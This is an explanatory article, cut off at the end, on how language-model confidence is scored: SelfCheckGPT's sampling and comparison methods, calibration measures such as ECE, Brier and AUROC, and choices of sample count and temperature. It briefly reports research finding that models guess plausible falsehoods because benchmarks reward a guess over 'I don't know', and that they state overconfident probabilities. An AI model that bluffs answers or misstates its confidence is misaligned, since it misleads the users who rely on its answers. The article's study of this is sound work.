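# Multi-stage prompting for language-model confidence, from SelfCheckGPT to two-step questioning

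## What a confidence pipeline does and how its scores are judged

A confidence pipeline estimates how likely a language model's answer is to be correct. It starts with a question and the model's answer, the *main response*, and uses further prompts to produce a score, usually between 0 and 1. Some pipelines ask the model the same question again and check whether the new answers agree with the main response. Others ask the model directly how likely its answer is to be correct, and some do both.

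Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to write a confidence level next to its answers to arithmetic problems. Two months later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, which they called self-evaluation. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, introduced the use of repeated answers to check whole passages using only the model's text.

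### How a model comes to write something false

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw number, the logit $z_k$, for every token $k$ in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The software then draws the next token at random with those probabilities. The temperature $T$ sets how random the draw is. If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at $T=1$, their probabilities are about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at $T=0.5$, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at $T=2$. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of drawing the most probable token approaches 1.

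Manakul and colleagues use two unfinished sentences to show why next-word probabilities matter for truth. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training data often included the name will probably put most of its probability on "footballer" and very little on "carpenter". After "John Smith is a", the probability may be spread almost evenly across professions, so whichever one the model produces is close to a guess, even though the sentence reads just as well.

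*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. In the paper's opening example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three separate attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

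Birthdays are hard because no pattern connects them to anything else a model has learned. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. They argue that later training doesn't stop the guessing because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. This would explain why instructing the model to answer only if it knew had so little effect, and why anyone who wants to know how far to trust the date needs another way to find out.

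### What the user can see

An obvious place to look is the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens. Manakul and colleagues call methods that need these *grey-box*, and methods that need the network's internal activations *white-box*. A *black-box* method needs only the text. (Usage varies. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, count token probabilities as white-box access too.)

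Many users can see only a model's text, not its token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* states that token probabilities and temperature are supported only when reasoning effort is set to "none"; requests that include them at any other setting return an error. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that Claude Opus 5 rejects any temperature other than the default. A user of that model can still send the same question many times, but cannot copy the setup Manakul and colleagues used with GPT-3, which set temperature to 0 for the main response and 1 for the samples.

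Token probabilities don't reliably show how confident a model is in a claim, because they measure uncertainty about wording. Lin and colleagues point out that a claim with many possible paraphrases spreads its probability over all of them, so each one may look improbable even if the model has no doubt about the claim. A false claim can also have probable wording. In "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", an example from Xiong and colleagues, every word follows naturally from the ones before it.

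### The stages, with one question carried through

Xiong and colleagues divide black-box methods into prompting, sampling and aggregation. Counting a few more steps helps in practice, and the birthday question can illustrate all of them.

The pipeline starts with a main response, here DeepSeek-V3's first reply, 3 July. It can then send the same question again to get *samples*, here 15 June and 1 January. Alternatively, a later prompt can show the model its answer and ask how likely that answer is to be correct, which yields a *stated confidence*. Kalai and colleagues did not ask for one, so this example uses a hypothetical 80%.

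The pipeline then compares the samples with the main response. String matching is enough for dates in a fixed format, but a paragraph of biography needs a more flexible comparison, often by a *judge model* that decides whether a sample supports a given statement.

Aggregation turns the comparisons into one number. The simplest rule is the share of the $M$ samples $\hat{Y}_i$ that match the main response $\tilde{Y}$:

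$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}$$

Neither of the two samples is 3 July, so the score is 0. If one had matched, the score would have been 0.5. With two samples, the score can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, which is one reason to draw more.

The last stage is calibration. A matching share of 0.5 or a stated confidence of 80% has not yet been tested as a probability of being right. Someone with a few hundred graded answers from the same model can check how often the answers scored near 80% were correct. If 55% were, they can replace 0.80 with 0.55 from then on. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes this method, called histogram binning, along with others that fit a smooth curve. The word "calibration" is often used loosely here, but *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes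 the estimator, which produces a raw score, from the calibration method, which adjusts it, and the calibration level, which is how well the scores match accuracy.

In the birthday case, with the invented 80%, the two kinds of evidence conflict, which can happen because they are produced differently. Agreement between samples is a measurement of behaviour. It estimates how concentrated the model's answers are without relying on what the model writes about itself, but it fails when the model repeats the same error every time. A stated confidence is text generated token by token, like the answer, and can be wrong in the same way. However, it takes little compute (one extra prompt, or none), and it could in principle indicate doubt about an answer that the model would still keep giving.

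What the score describes is also somewhat ambiguous. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish confidence in one particular response from the chance that the model solves the question at all. If a model gets a question right in seven draws out of ten, its chance of solving it is 0.7. But any one answer is either right or wrong, so its ideal score would be 1 or 0. Kadavath and colleagues had made a similar distinction between P(True), the probability that a given answer is correct, and P(IK), for "I know", the probability that the model will answer the question correctly. The share of matching samples estimates how often the model gives a particular answer, which is not exactly either of these probabilities. That frequency equals the model's accuracy on the question only if the answer is right.

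### Calibration and discrimination

A score is *calibrated* if it agrees with how often answers turn out correct. Of 100 answers with a score of 0.8, about 80 should be right. In symbols, for a score $c$ and every value $p$,

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid c = p) = p.$$

*Discrimination* is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other, so judging a pipeline takes more than one measure.

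The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Guo and colleagues sort $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gives 0.9 as its confidence every time, and gets six right. All ten answers fall into one bin, with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so the ECE is 0.30.

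The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Every pair is a tie here, so the AUROC is 12/24, or 0.5, the value for pure guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged.

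The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 always scores 0.25. The toy case does worse, with a score of $(6 \times 0.01 + 4 \times 0.81)/10 = 0.33$. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, which we can see by giving the same ten answers different confidence scores.

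| Scores for ten answers, six of them right | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 for right answers, 0.2 for wrong ones | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 for right answers, 0.1 for wrong ones | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

The row with 0.6 throughout has a perfect ECE but is useless for deciding which answers to check. Real models can produce a similar result. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It answered 93.6% correctly and assigned 100% confidence to every answer. The resulting ECE of 0.064 looks excellent, but the confidences gave no information about which 6.4% were wrong.

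The Brier score also rewards honest reporting. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right, the expected penalty for a score $c$ is $q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2$, which is smallest at $c = q$. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. ECE is not one. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) show by simulation that an estimator that ignores the answers can have both a good ECE and a good AUROC.

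*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier models. Several had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random baseline despite reasonable accuracy, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. An ECE over a mixed test set can hide part of that pattern, because hard and easy questions with the same confidence fall in the same bin, where their opposite gaps between confidence and accuracy cancel.

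When errors are very common or very rare, researchers often report the area under the precision-recall curve instead of AUROC, or alongside it. If the aim is to flag false sentences, precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of all false sentences that are flagged. Moving the threshold for flagging traces the curve, and the area under it summarizes performance across thresholds.

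The chance level of this area equals the target class's share of the data, rather than a fixed 0.5. In the GPT-3 biographies that Manakul and colleagues annotated, 1,392 of 1,908 sentences contained something false, so on a scale of 100 a random detector of false sentences gets 72.96 and a random detector of accurate sentences gets 27.04. Scoring sentences by GPT-3's own token probabilities gave 83.21 and 53.97 on those two tasks. The second result is more impressive because it is about twice its chance level.

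### The same names for different measures

*Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (2020) notes that ECE depends on the bins. The effect can be large, so anyone comparing numbers across papers should check the definitions first. Suppose ten answers have confidence 0.82 and all are right, while another ten have confidence 0.88 and seven are right. With a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is 0. Splitting the bin at 0.85 raises the ECE to 0.18. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions in each.

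*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which later work cites often, departs from the common definitions of ECE and the Brier score. Its ECE averages squared gaps, which would turn the toy case's 0.30 into 0.09. It computes the Brier score after temperature scaling, a calibration method that adjusts finished confidences with a single fitted parameter and is unrelated to the sampling temperature. In the toy case, temperature scaling would move every 0.9 to 0.6 and cut the Brier score from 0.33 to 0.24, so this version penalizes overconfidence much less.

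The "AUC" that Tian and colleagues report is the easiest of their measures to misread. It is the area under a curve of selective accuracy against coverage, which shows the accuracy of the most confident answers for every share of answers kept. Chance-level ranking gives an area equal to the model's overall accuracy, so the toy case scores 0.6 where its AUROC is 0.5, and a perfect ranking of the same ten answers would score only about 0.9. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Tian and colleagues list an AUC of 0.418 for one method. That would be worse than chance as an AUROC, but as an area under selective accuracy it is what random ranking would give on a test where the model gets 42% of the questions right.

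## How to check a response with SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues designed SelfCheckGPT to compare whole passages, such as biographies, without using a database of facts. These passages can differ in wording, order and length even when all their facts agree. The method relies on the assumption that a model will repeat what it has learned about a subject across samples, while the details it makes up will vary.

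### The procedure

1. The model writes the main response $R$ at temperature 0.
2. The same prompt goes to the model $N$ more times at temperature 1, without the main response or the earlier samples in view. This produces the samples $S^1, \dots, S^N$.
3. Software splits the main response into sentences $r_1, \dots, r_I$.
4. A comparison method checks each sentence against each sample and returns a number $x_i^n$, usually between 0 (sample $n$ agrees with sentence $i$) and 1 (it doesn't).
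5. Averaging over the samples gives a score for each sentence, and averaging over the sentences gives a score for the passage:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n, \qquad S(R) = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I} S(i)$$

The number of comparisons is the number of sentences in the response multiplied by the number of samples. Manakul and colleagues annotated 238 GPT-3 biographies of about eight sentences each and drew 20 samples per biography, so checking one biography takes about 160 comparisons.

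They proposed five ways of doing step 4. The choice matters, because the same sentence and samples can produce very different scores.

### The Yes/No prompt

One option is to ask a judge model. The prompt gives the sample as context, puts the sentence below it, and ends: "Is the sentence supported by the context above? Answer Yes or No." The reply becomes a number:

$$x_i^n = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the judge answers Yes} \\ 1 & \text{if the judge answers No} \\ 0.5 & \text{for anything else} \end{cases}$$

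This method did best in the original experiments, with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

Suppose a model writes two sentences about an invented scientist: "Elena Marsh is a Canadian marine biologist. She received her doctorate from Dalhousie University in 1998." All five samples describe her as a Canadian marine biologist, so the judge answers Yes five times and the first sentence scores 0. The samples differ on the doctorate:

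| Sample | Doctorate in the sample | Judge's reply | $x_2^n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dalhousie, 1998 | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | Toronto, 1998 | No | 1 |
| 3 | McGill, 1998 | No | 1 |
| 4 | No mention | No | 1 |
| 5 | Dalhousie, no year | "Partly" | 0.5 |

The second sentence scores $(0+1+1+1+0.5)/5 = 0.70$, and the passage scores $(0+0.70)/2 = 0.35$.

A high score means that the text is probably a hallucination, so we subtract the score from 1 to get confidence. The passage then has a confidence of 0.65, and the two sentences have 1.00 and 0.30. These values still need calibrating. Anyone who skips the subtraction will rank the answers backwards, and an AUROC of 0.8 will appear as 0.2. For this reason, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) converts every method's output to confidence before comparing them.

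### Natural language inference

Natural language inference, or NLI, is the task of deciding how one text (the hypothesis) relates to another (the premise). The premise can entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or do neither, in which case the pair is "neutral". SelfCheckGPT takes the whole sample as the premise and the sentence from the main response as the hypothesis. A classifier much smaller than a modern chatbot, DeBERTa-v3-large, computes a logit $z_e$ for entailment and a logit $z_c$ for contradiction. The score is contradiction's share of the two:

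$$x_i^n = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\exp(z_e) + \exp(z_c)}$$

For example, if $z_e = -1$ and $z_c = 1$, the score is $2.72/(0.37+2.72) = 0.88$. The score depends only on the difference between the logits, so two equal logits give 0.5 whether they are both high or both low.

The formula has no term for the neutral class. According to the classifier's model card, Hugging Face's *DeBERTa-v3 (large) fine-tuned to Multi-NLI (MNLI)*, the training data had all three labels, and the developers removed the neutral output afterwards. In the card's test pair, the premise is a news sentence in which the footballer Kyle Walker keeps the captaincy after reports about his private life, and the hypothesis is "Kyle Walker has a personal issue". The classifier gives entailment a probability of 0.708 and contradiction 0.292. Many readers would probably choose neutral, because the news sentence hints at a personal issue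 without stating one, but the classifier has to divide all of its probability between the other two labels.

Long samples may also limit the classifier's performance, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *LUQ*, a method that adapts SelfCheckGPT to score the model's uncertainty about a whole question. One of their variants compares the sentence being checked with each sentence of the sample separately and keeps the highest entailment probability. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, cuts the classifier's input off at 512 tokens, so a supporting detail near the end of a longer sample may never reach the classifier.

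### Similarity, questions and word counts

In their code documentation, Manakul and colleagues run all five methods on one short biography, which helps show how the other three work. The first sentence describes Michael Alan Weiner, born on March 31, 1942, as an American radio host. The second is "He is the host of The Savage Nation." Both sentences are true; Weiner broadcasts as Michael Savage.

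Two of the three samples repeat the first sentence word for word, while the other gives Weiner's birth year as 1960 and his nationality as Canadian. None repeats the second sentence. One calls the programme *The Savage Country*, one has Weiner working at *The New York Times*, and one gives him a PhD from MIT and leaves out the programme.

| Method | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
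| Yes/No prompt | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| NLI | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| BERTScore | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Single-word counts, average | 3.18 | 3.28 |
| Single-word counts, maximum | 3.48 | 4.57 |

All five methods find the second sentence more doubtful, though by very different margins.

**BERTScore** measures how similar two sentences are. A language model turns each token into a vector that depends on its context, and the measure then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other sentence. SelfCheckGPT finds the closest match for $r_i$ among the sentences $s_k^n$ of each sample, averages those similarities, and subtracts the result from 1:

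$$S_{\text{BERT}}(i) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_k B(r_i, s_k^n)$$

The score is low when every sample has a sentence much like this one, but similar sentences can still contradict each other. For Weiner's first sentence, the two identical copies have a similarity of 1, so an overall score of 0.07 means that the third sample's version has a similarity of about 0.79, despite the wrong birth date and nationality. That version adds only 0.21 to the total before averaging, while the Yes/No judge gives the same pair 1 and the NLI classifier gives it nearly 1.

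**Multiple-choice questions** test whether the samples lead to the same answers as the main response. One set of models writes questions about the sentence, each with four options. Another model answers each question from the main response and then again from each sample. If $N_m$ samples lead to the same answer as the main response and $N_n$ lead to a different one, the simple score for a question $q$ is the share that differ:

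$$S_{\text{QA}}(i,q) = \frac{N_n}{N_m + N_n}$$

The sentence score is the average over its questions, of which there are five per sentence in the Weiner example. Manakul and colleagues recommend a version based on Bayes' theorem, which starts from even odds that the sentence is false. With the settings in the documentation, it assumes that a sample's answer will match 80% of the time if the sentence is true and differ 80% of the time if it is false. Each mismatch then multiplies the odds of falsehood by $0.8/0.2 = 4$, and each match divides them by 4:

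$$S_{\text{QA}}(i,q) = \frac{4^{N_n}}{4^{N_m} + 4^{N_n}}$$

Four matches and one mismatch give a score of 0.2 by simple counting but 0.015 by this formula. The formula treats the samples as independent evidence, so its score is too low when a model tends to repeat the same mistake.

**N-gram counts** are the cheapest method, since they need no second neural network. An n-gram is a run of $n$ tokens. The method pools the samples and the main response into one small body of text and estimates each token's probability $\tilde{p}_{ij}$ from how often it occurs there. A sentence of $J$ tokens then has two possible scores, one for its average token and one for its rarest:

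$$S_{\text{avg}}(i) = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \log \tilde{p}_{ij}, \qquad S_{\text{max}}(i) = \max_j\left(-\log \tilde{p}_{ij}\right)$$

With $n = 1$, we can reproduce the documentation's numbers by hand. The main response and three samples contain 97 tokens, counting punctuation marks. "Nation" occurs once, in the main response, so its score is $-\log(1/97) = 4.57$, the highest in the second sentence. The rarest tokens in the first sentence, such as "1942", occur three times and score $-\log(3/97) = 3.48$. The two sentences' average scores differ much less, because "he", "is", "the" and "host" are common in the samples regardless of the programme's name.

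These scores have no upper limit, so subtracting them from 1 makes no sense. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) rescales the average to between 0 and 1 with $1 - \exp(-S_{\text{avg}})$. For the Weiner sentences this gives 0.959 and 0.962, which hardly differ. The paper also describes higher values as more consistent, although its formula rises as the response becomes less probable under the samples. It helps to check the direction of any such score on a few obvious cases before using it.

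### When a sample leaves out a true detail

A sample can fail to support a sentence by contradicting it or by not mentioning its topic. Omissions are common in biographies because a short passage can't include everything. If a true but minor fact appears in one of five samples, a method that counts omissions as contradictions gives it an inconsistency score of 0.8, the same as a fact that four samples contradict.

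The Yes/No prompt asks whether the context supports the sentence, so the judge should answer No if the context doesn't mention the claim. In the Marsh example, sample 4 doesn't mention a doctorate and counts as much against the sentence as sample 2, which names another university. In practice, judges are less strict. No sample in the Weiner example supports the sentence about *The Savage Nation*, so a strict judge would have answered No three times, for a score of 1. The documented score of 0.67 means that the judge answered Yes for one sample or gave unclear replies for two.

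Dropping the neutral class, which covers omissions, doesn't necessarily make the NLI formula more forgiving, because a sample that omits a claim still counts toward the average. Its score depends on which of the two remaining logits is larger. For Weiner's second sentence, the average over three samples is 0.975. No sample can score above 1, so even the one that only mentions a PhD must have scored at least 0.925. In the Kyle Walker example, another pair close to neutral scored 0.292, so such pairs can score high or low.

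Suppose a sample omits the detail and the full classifier gives logits of −1 for entailment, 3 for neutral and 1 for contradiction. Neutral is clearly the best label. The hallucination score then depends heavily on the formula:

| Formula | Score | How it treats an omission |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction against entailment only, as in SelfCheckGPT | 0.88 | Forces a choice between the other two |
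| Contradiction among all three classes | 0.12 | Counts it in the sentence's favour |
| 1 minus entailment among all three classes | 0.98 | Counts it against the sentence |

Published versions share a name but differ on this point. *SelfCheckGPT-NLI* in *OpenHalDet* uses the probability of contradiction among all three classes, so it would give this sample a score of 0.12. Wang and Zhang restate the original two-class formula and note that it differs from the usual three-class one.

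Zhang and colleagues keep the two-class formula, arguing that neutral sentences generally don't affect how factual a response is. They measure entailment rather than contradiction because a sample that doesn't contradict a sentence may be irrelevant to it. That is a good reason when there are three classes, but with two, the probabilities of entailment and contradiction add up to 1, so switching between them only reverses the score.

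Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, tested all three treatments on five models and two sets of questions. When they checked single claims, plain entailment, which counts omissions against the claim, had the best AUROC in all ten combinations of model and question set. This suggests that an omission is some evidence against a claim, because a model is less likely to repeat a detail it made up.

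SelfCheckGPT checks whole sentences, and the evidence on which formula scores them best is mixed. Bouchard and colleagues averaged the sentence scores in each biography and correlated the result with the share of its sentences that were correct. For GPT-4o-mini, plain entailment had the highest correlation, 0.50, compared with 0.39 for the two-class formula and 0.34 for the version that counts omissions in the sentence's favour. For GPT-4o the order was reversed, with correlations of 0.25, 0.33 and 0.43 respectively. Sentences in their data contained about five claims on average, and a sample will rarely entail all five, so plain entailment may penalize many entirely true sentences.

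When a sample omits a fact, BERTScore still compares the response's sentence with the closest one in the sample, even if that one is about something else, so the omission usually counts for less than a full point. In an n-gram model, an omission only makes a word rarer than it would otherwise have been. If the third Weiner sample had ended with the sentence about *The Savage Nation* instead of the PhD, the maximum score would have fallen from 4.57 to 3.90.

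The multiple-choice method is the only one of the five with a separate test for missing information. An extra model estimates whether a sample contains enough information to answer the question. Simple counting can ignore samples below a threshold, while the recommended Bayesian version weights each sample by its estimated answerability. A sample that doesn't mention Weiner's programme should have almost no effect on a question about it. If no sample mentions it, both counts are close to 0 and the score is $1/(1+1) = 0.5$, which is a reasonable value for no evidence. Both versions depend on the extra model recognizing when a sample doesn't contain the answer.

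Developers have also changed the Yes/No method to soften the penalty. In the SelfCheckGPT baseline in *FaithSCAN* (2026), a study of questions about images, the judge gives a contradiction score from 0 to 1, with 0.4 to 0.6 for a partial mismatch or an underspecified answer. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing model safety, accepts a factual statement if at least 2 of 10 samples agree with it. A true but minor fact that appears in one sample out of five would probably pass this test, but so would a false one that appears as often.

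### When one sentence contains several claims

Most sentences in a biography make more than one claim, but SelfCheckGPT gives each sentence a single score. Suppose Elena Marsh did receive her doctorate in 1998, but from Toronto rather than Dalhousie, so the sentence in the main response has the right year and the wrong university. Samples 1, 2 and 3 all give 1998, so the year alone would score 0.4 with the Yes/No prompt. Samples 1 and 5 name Dalhousie, so the university alone would score 0.6. The whole sentence scored 0.70, higher than either part, because a sample has to agree with both claims to get a Yes. That score doesn't show which claim is wrong, and it loses the evidence for the year from samples 2 and 3.

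Similarity and word counts err in the other direction. They average over tokens, so they can miss one wrong word in a long, mostly accurate sentence, as BERTScore did with Weiner's birth date.

Sentences often mix true and false claims. In tests by Bouchard and colleagues, an automatic grader compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies with Wikipedia and marked 72% of individual claims as correct, but only 46% of sentences. (The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, since the first leaves out subjective claims.) Even a perfect sentence-level check would therefore flag more than half of the sentences, including much that is true. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) addresses this by extracting the individual facts and scoring each one, which requires more model calls.

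Sentence scores also suit the data researchers have used to test them. Manakul and colleagues labelled each GPT-3 sentence as accurate or as having a minor or major inaccuracy. Researchers can use these labels to test whether a method finds inaccurate sentences, but not whether it identifies which part of a sentence is wrong.

Averaging over sentences causes the same loss at the passage level. If seven sentences in a biography score 0 and the eighth is entirely invented and scores 1, the passage scores 0.125. *OpenHalDet* takes the highest sentence score instead of the mean, which would raise this passage to 1 and the Marsh passage from 0.35 to 0.70. The better rule depends on the purpose. When Bouchard and colleagues scored whole responses by their least certain part instead of the mean, the correlation with overall factuality fell by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. They still suggest the stricter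 rule for high-risk uses, where a single unsupported claim matters more than the general quality of the text.

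## How to choose the samples, the comparison method and the judge

Running SelfCheckGPT requires choosing the number of samples, the sampling temperature, a method for comparing the samples with the response and, if that method needs one, a judge model. Manakul and colleagues tested most of these choices in 2023 on a single set of GPT-3 passages. Their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the trade-offs still matter, and later work addresses some of the questions they left open.

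### The 2023 experiment

The subjects came from WikiBio, a collection of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia articles. The researchers kept the longest fifth of the paragraphs, to avoid very obscure subjects, and picked 238 at random, mostly about people. GPT-3 wrote a passage on each subject, averaging 185 tokens. Together the passages had 1,908 sentences, which human annotators sorted into three groups:

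- 516 (27.0%) were accurate.
- 631 (33.1%) had a minor inaccuracy, meaning that something in the sentence was false but it was still about the subject.
- 761 (39.9%) had a major inaccuracy, meaning that GPT-3 had made up the whole sentence.

Two annotators labelled 201 of the sentences. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.595 with three labels and 0.748 with the two kinds of inaccuracy merged. They agreed fairly well on whether a sentence contained an error, but less well on how serious the error was. When they disagreed, the researchers kept the harsher label.

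The main task was to find sentences with any error. A harder task was to find wholly invented sentences, after excluding 32 passages that GPT-3 had made up from start to finish. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for both tasks and for finding accurate sentences. The last column gives the Pearson correlation between a method's passage scores and the human scores. All values are multiplied by 100, and every SelfCheckGPT method used 20 samples.

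| Method | Any error | Wholly invented (harder task) | Accurate | Passage correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 72.96 | 29.72 | 27.04 | – |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, average | 83.21 | 38.89 | 53.97 | 57.04 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, least likely token | 87.51 | 35.88 | 50.46 | 57.83 |
| BERTScore | 81.96 | 45.96 | 44.23 | 58.18 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 84.26 | 40.06 | 48.14 | 61.07 |
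| Single-word counts, maximum | 85.63 | 41.04 | 58.47 | 64.71 |
| NLI | 92.50 | 45.17 | 66.08 | 74.14 |
| Yes/No prompt | 93.42 | 53.19 | 67.09 | 78.32 |

Chance level on the main task was 72.96, because 73% of the sentences contained errors. The Yes/No prompt scored 93.42, which is 76% of the way from chance to a perfect score. On the harder task, where chance level was 29.72, it scored 53.19, only 33% of the way.

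NLI and the Yes/No prompt beat GPT-3's own token probabilities in every column. The three simpler methods (BERTScore, multiple-choice questions and word counts) did not, and on the main task the probability of the least likely token was a better signal than any of them. Users who can't see a model's token probabilities can't easily substitute another model's. When Manakul and colleagues scored the same passages with the probabilities of LLaMA-30B, an open-weight model, the best correlation was 35.57.

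BERTScore was the weakest SelfCheckGPT method on the main task but came second on the harder one. This is probably because it separates invented sentences from slightly wrong ones, whereas a Yes/No judge should answer No to both. A single wrong date, for example, hardly changes a BERTScore.

Detection seems to be harder with newer models. On GPT-3's passages, the NLI method got 54% of the way from chance to a perfect score in finding accurate sentences. Bouchard and colleagues applied the same two-class formula to biographies from five newer models, and their figures work out at between 21% and 32% on that scale. Their study also differed in using another classifier, 10 samples and an automatic grader. GPT-3's 32 fully invented passages may also have made its errors easier to find. Biographies are a narrow test, and later benchmarks such as *OpenHalDet* cover more kinds of text.

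### How many samples to draw

In the 2023 experiment, results improved smoothly as the number of samples grew, but the gains shrank. The word-count method needed the most samples before its results levelled off. For the Yes/No prompt, using 4 samples instead of 20 took a fifth of the computation and lowered the passage correlation only from 78.32 to 76.47.

Passage correlations make small numbers of samples look better than they are for single sentences. Suppose that half of all possible samples would support a certain sentence. The standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/4} = 0.25$ with 4 samples and 0.11 with 20. A passage score averages about eight sentences, which would reduce these errors to about 0.09 and 0.04 if they were independent. (They aren't fully independent, because every sentence faces the same samples.)

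This noise seems to have a limited effect, even for small units of text. When Bouchard and colleagues scored individual claims, going from 1 sample to 3 raised AUROC by roughly 0.05 to 0.07, while going beyond 5 typically added less than 0.01. The results for sentences were similar. When a comparison method performed close to chance, extra samples added little or nothing, so drawing more won't fix a poor method.

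*FactSelfCheck* reports mixed results from adding samples. On the WikiBio passages, hallucination detection improved modestly up to 20 samples. On another dataset, FavaMultiSamples, it got worse as the number of samples rose. The paper's explanation is that methods with few samples treat normal variation as a sign of error and so overestimate hallucination. Five samples is a reasonable starting point, but a few other values are worth testing on one's own data.

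The number of samples doesn't have to be the same for every question. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) estimates semantic entropy, a measure of how widely samples spread across different meanings, by drawing more samples for harder questions. This method matched the AUROC of the standard estimator with 59% of the samples. A similar approach might work for passages, starting with three samples and drawing more only if they disagree about some sentence.

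### What temperature to use

If the sampling temperature is too low, the samples mostly repeat the main response, including its errors. If it is too high, they differ even on facts the model usually gets right.

A small calculation shows both effects. Suppose a model is unsure about one question and gives the three possible answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. It is surer about a second question, where the probabilities at the same temperature are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The table shows how often a sample repeats the most probable answer to each question, assuming each answer is a single token.

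| Temperature | Unsure fact | Surer fact | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

With these numbers, the two facts are easiest to tell apart at a temperature near 1, but the best temperature would differ for other probabilities. Agreement rates also change with temperature, so a threshold or calibration curve fitted at one temperature won't be valid at another.

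Experiments have not found a single best sampling temperature. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) ran SelfCheckGPT on TriviaQA with the small open model Llama-3.2-3B. AUROC rose from 0.842 at temperature 0.6 to 0.862 at 0.8 and 0.874 at 1.0, but for one fine-tuned version, 0.8 was the best of the three. In preliminary tests for *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025), the public SelfCheckGPT tool did best at 0.5. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tried five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. Higher temperatures made the answers more varied without consistently improving AUROC, and the best temperature depended on the dataset.

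There is less evidence about temperature for long responses, because Bouchard and colleagues kept it fixed. The differences in the TriviaQA test were small, so users whose model accepts only its default temperature may not lose much.

### Samples or a reference text

Samples substitute for a trustworthy source. To test how well they do this, Manakul and colleagues replaced them with the opening paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article and ran the same comparisons.

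| Method and evidence | Any error | Wholly invented (harder task) | Accurate | Passage correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/No prompt, 20 samples | 93.42 | 53.19 | 67.09 | 78.32 |
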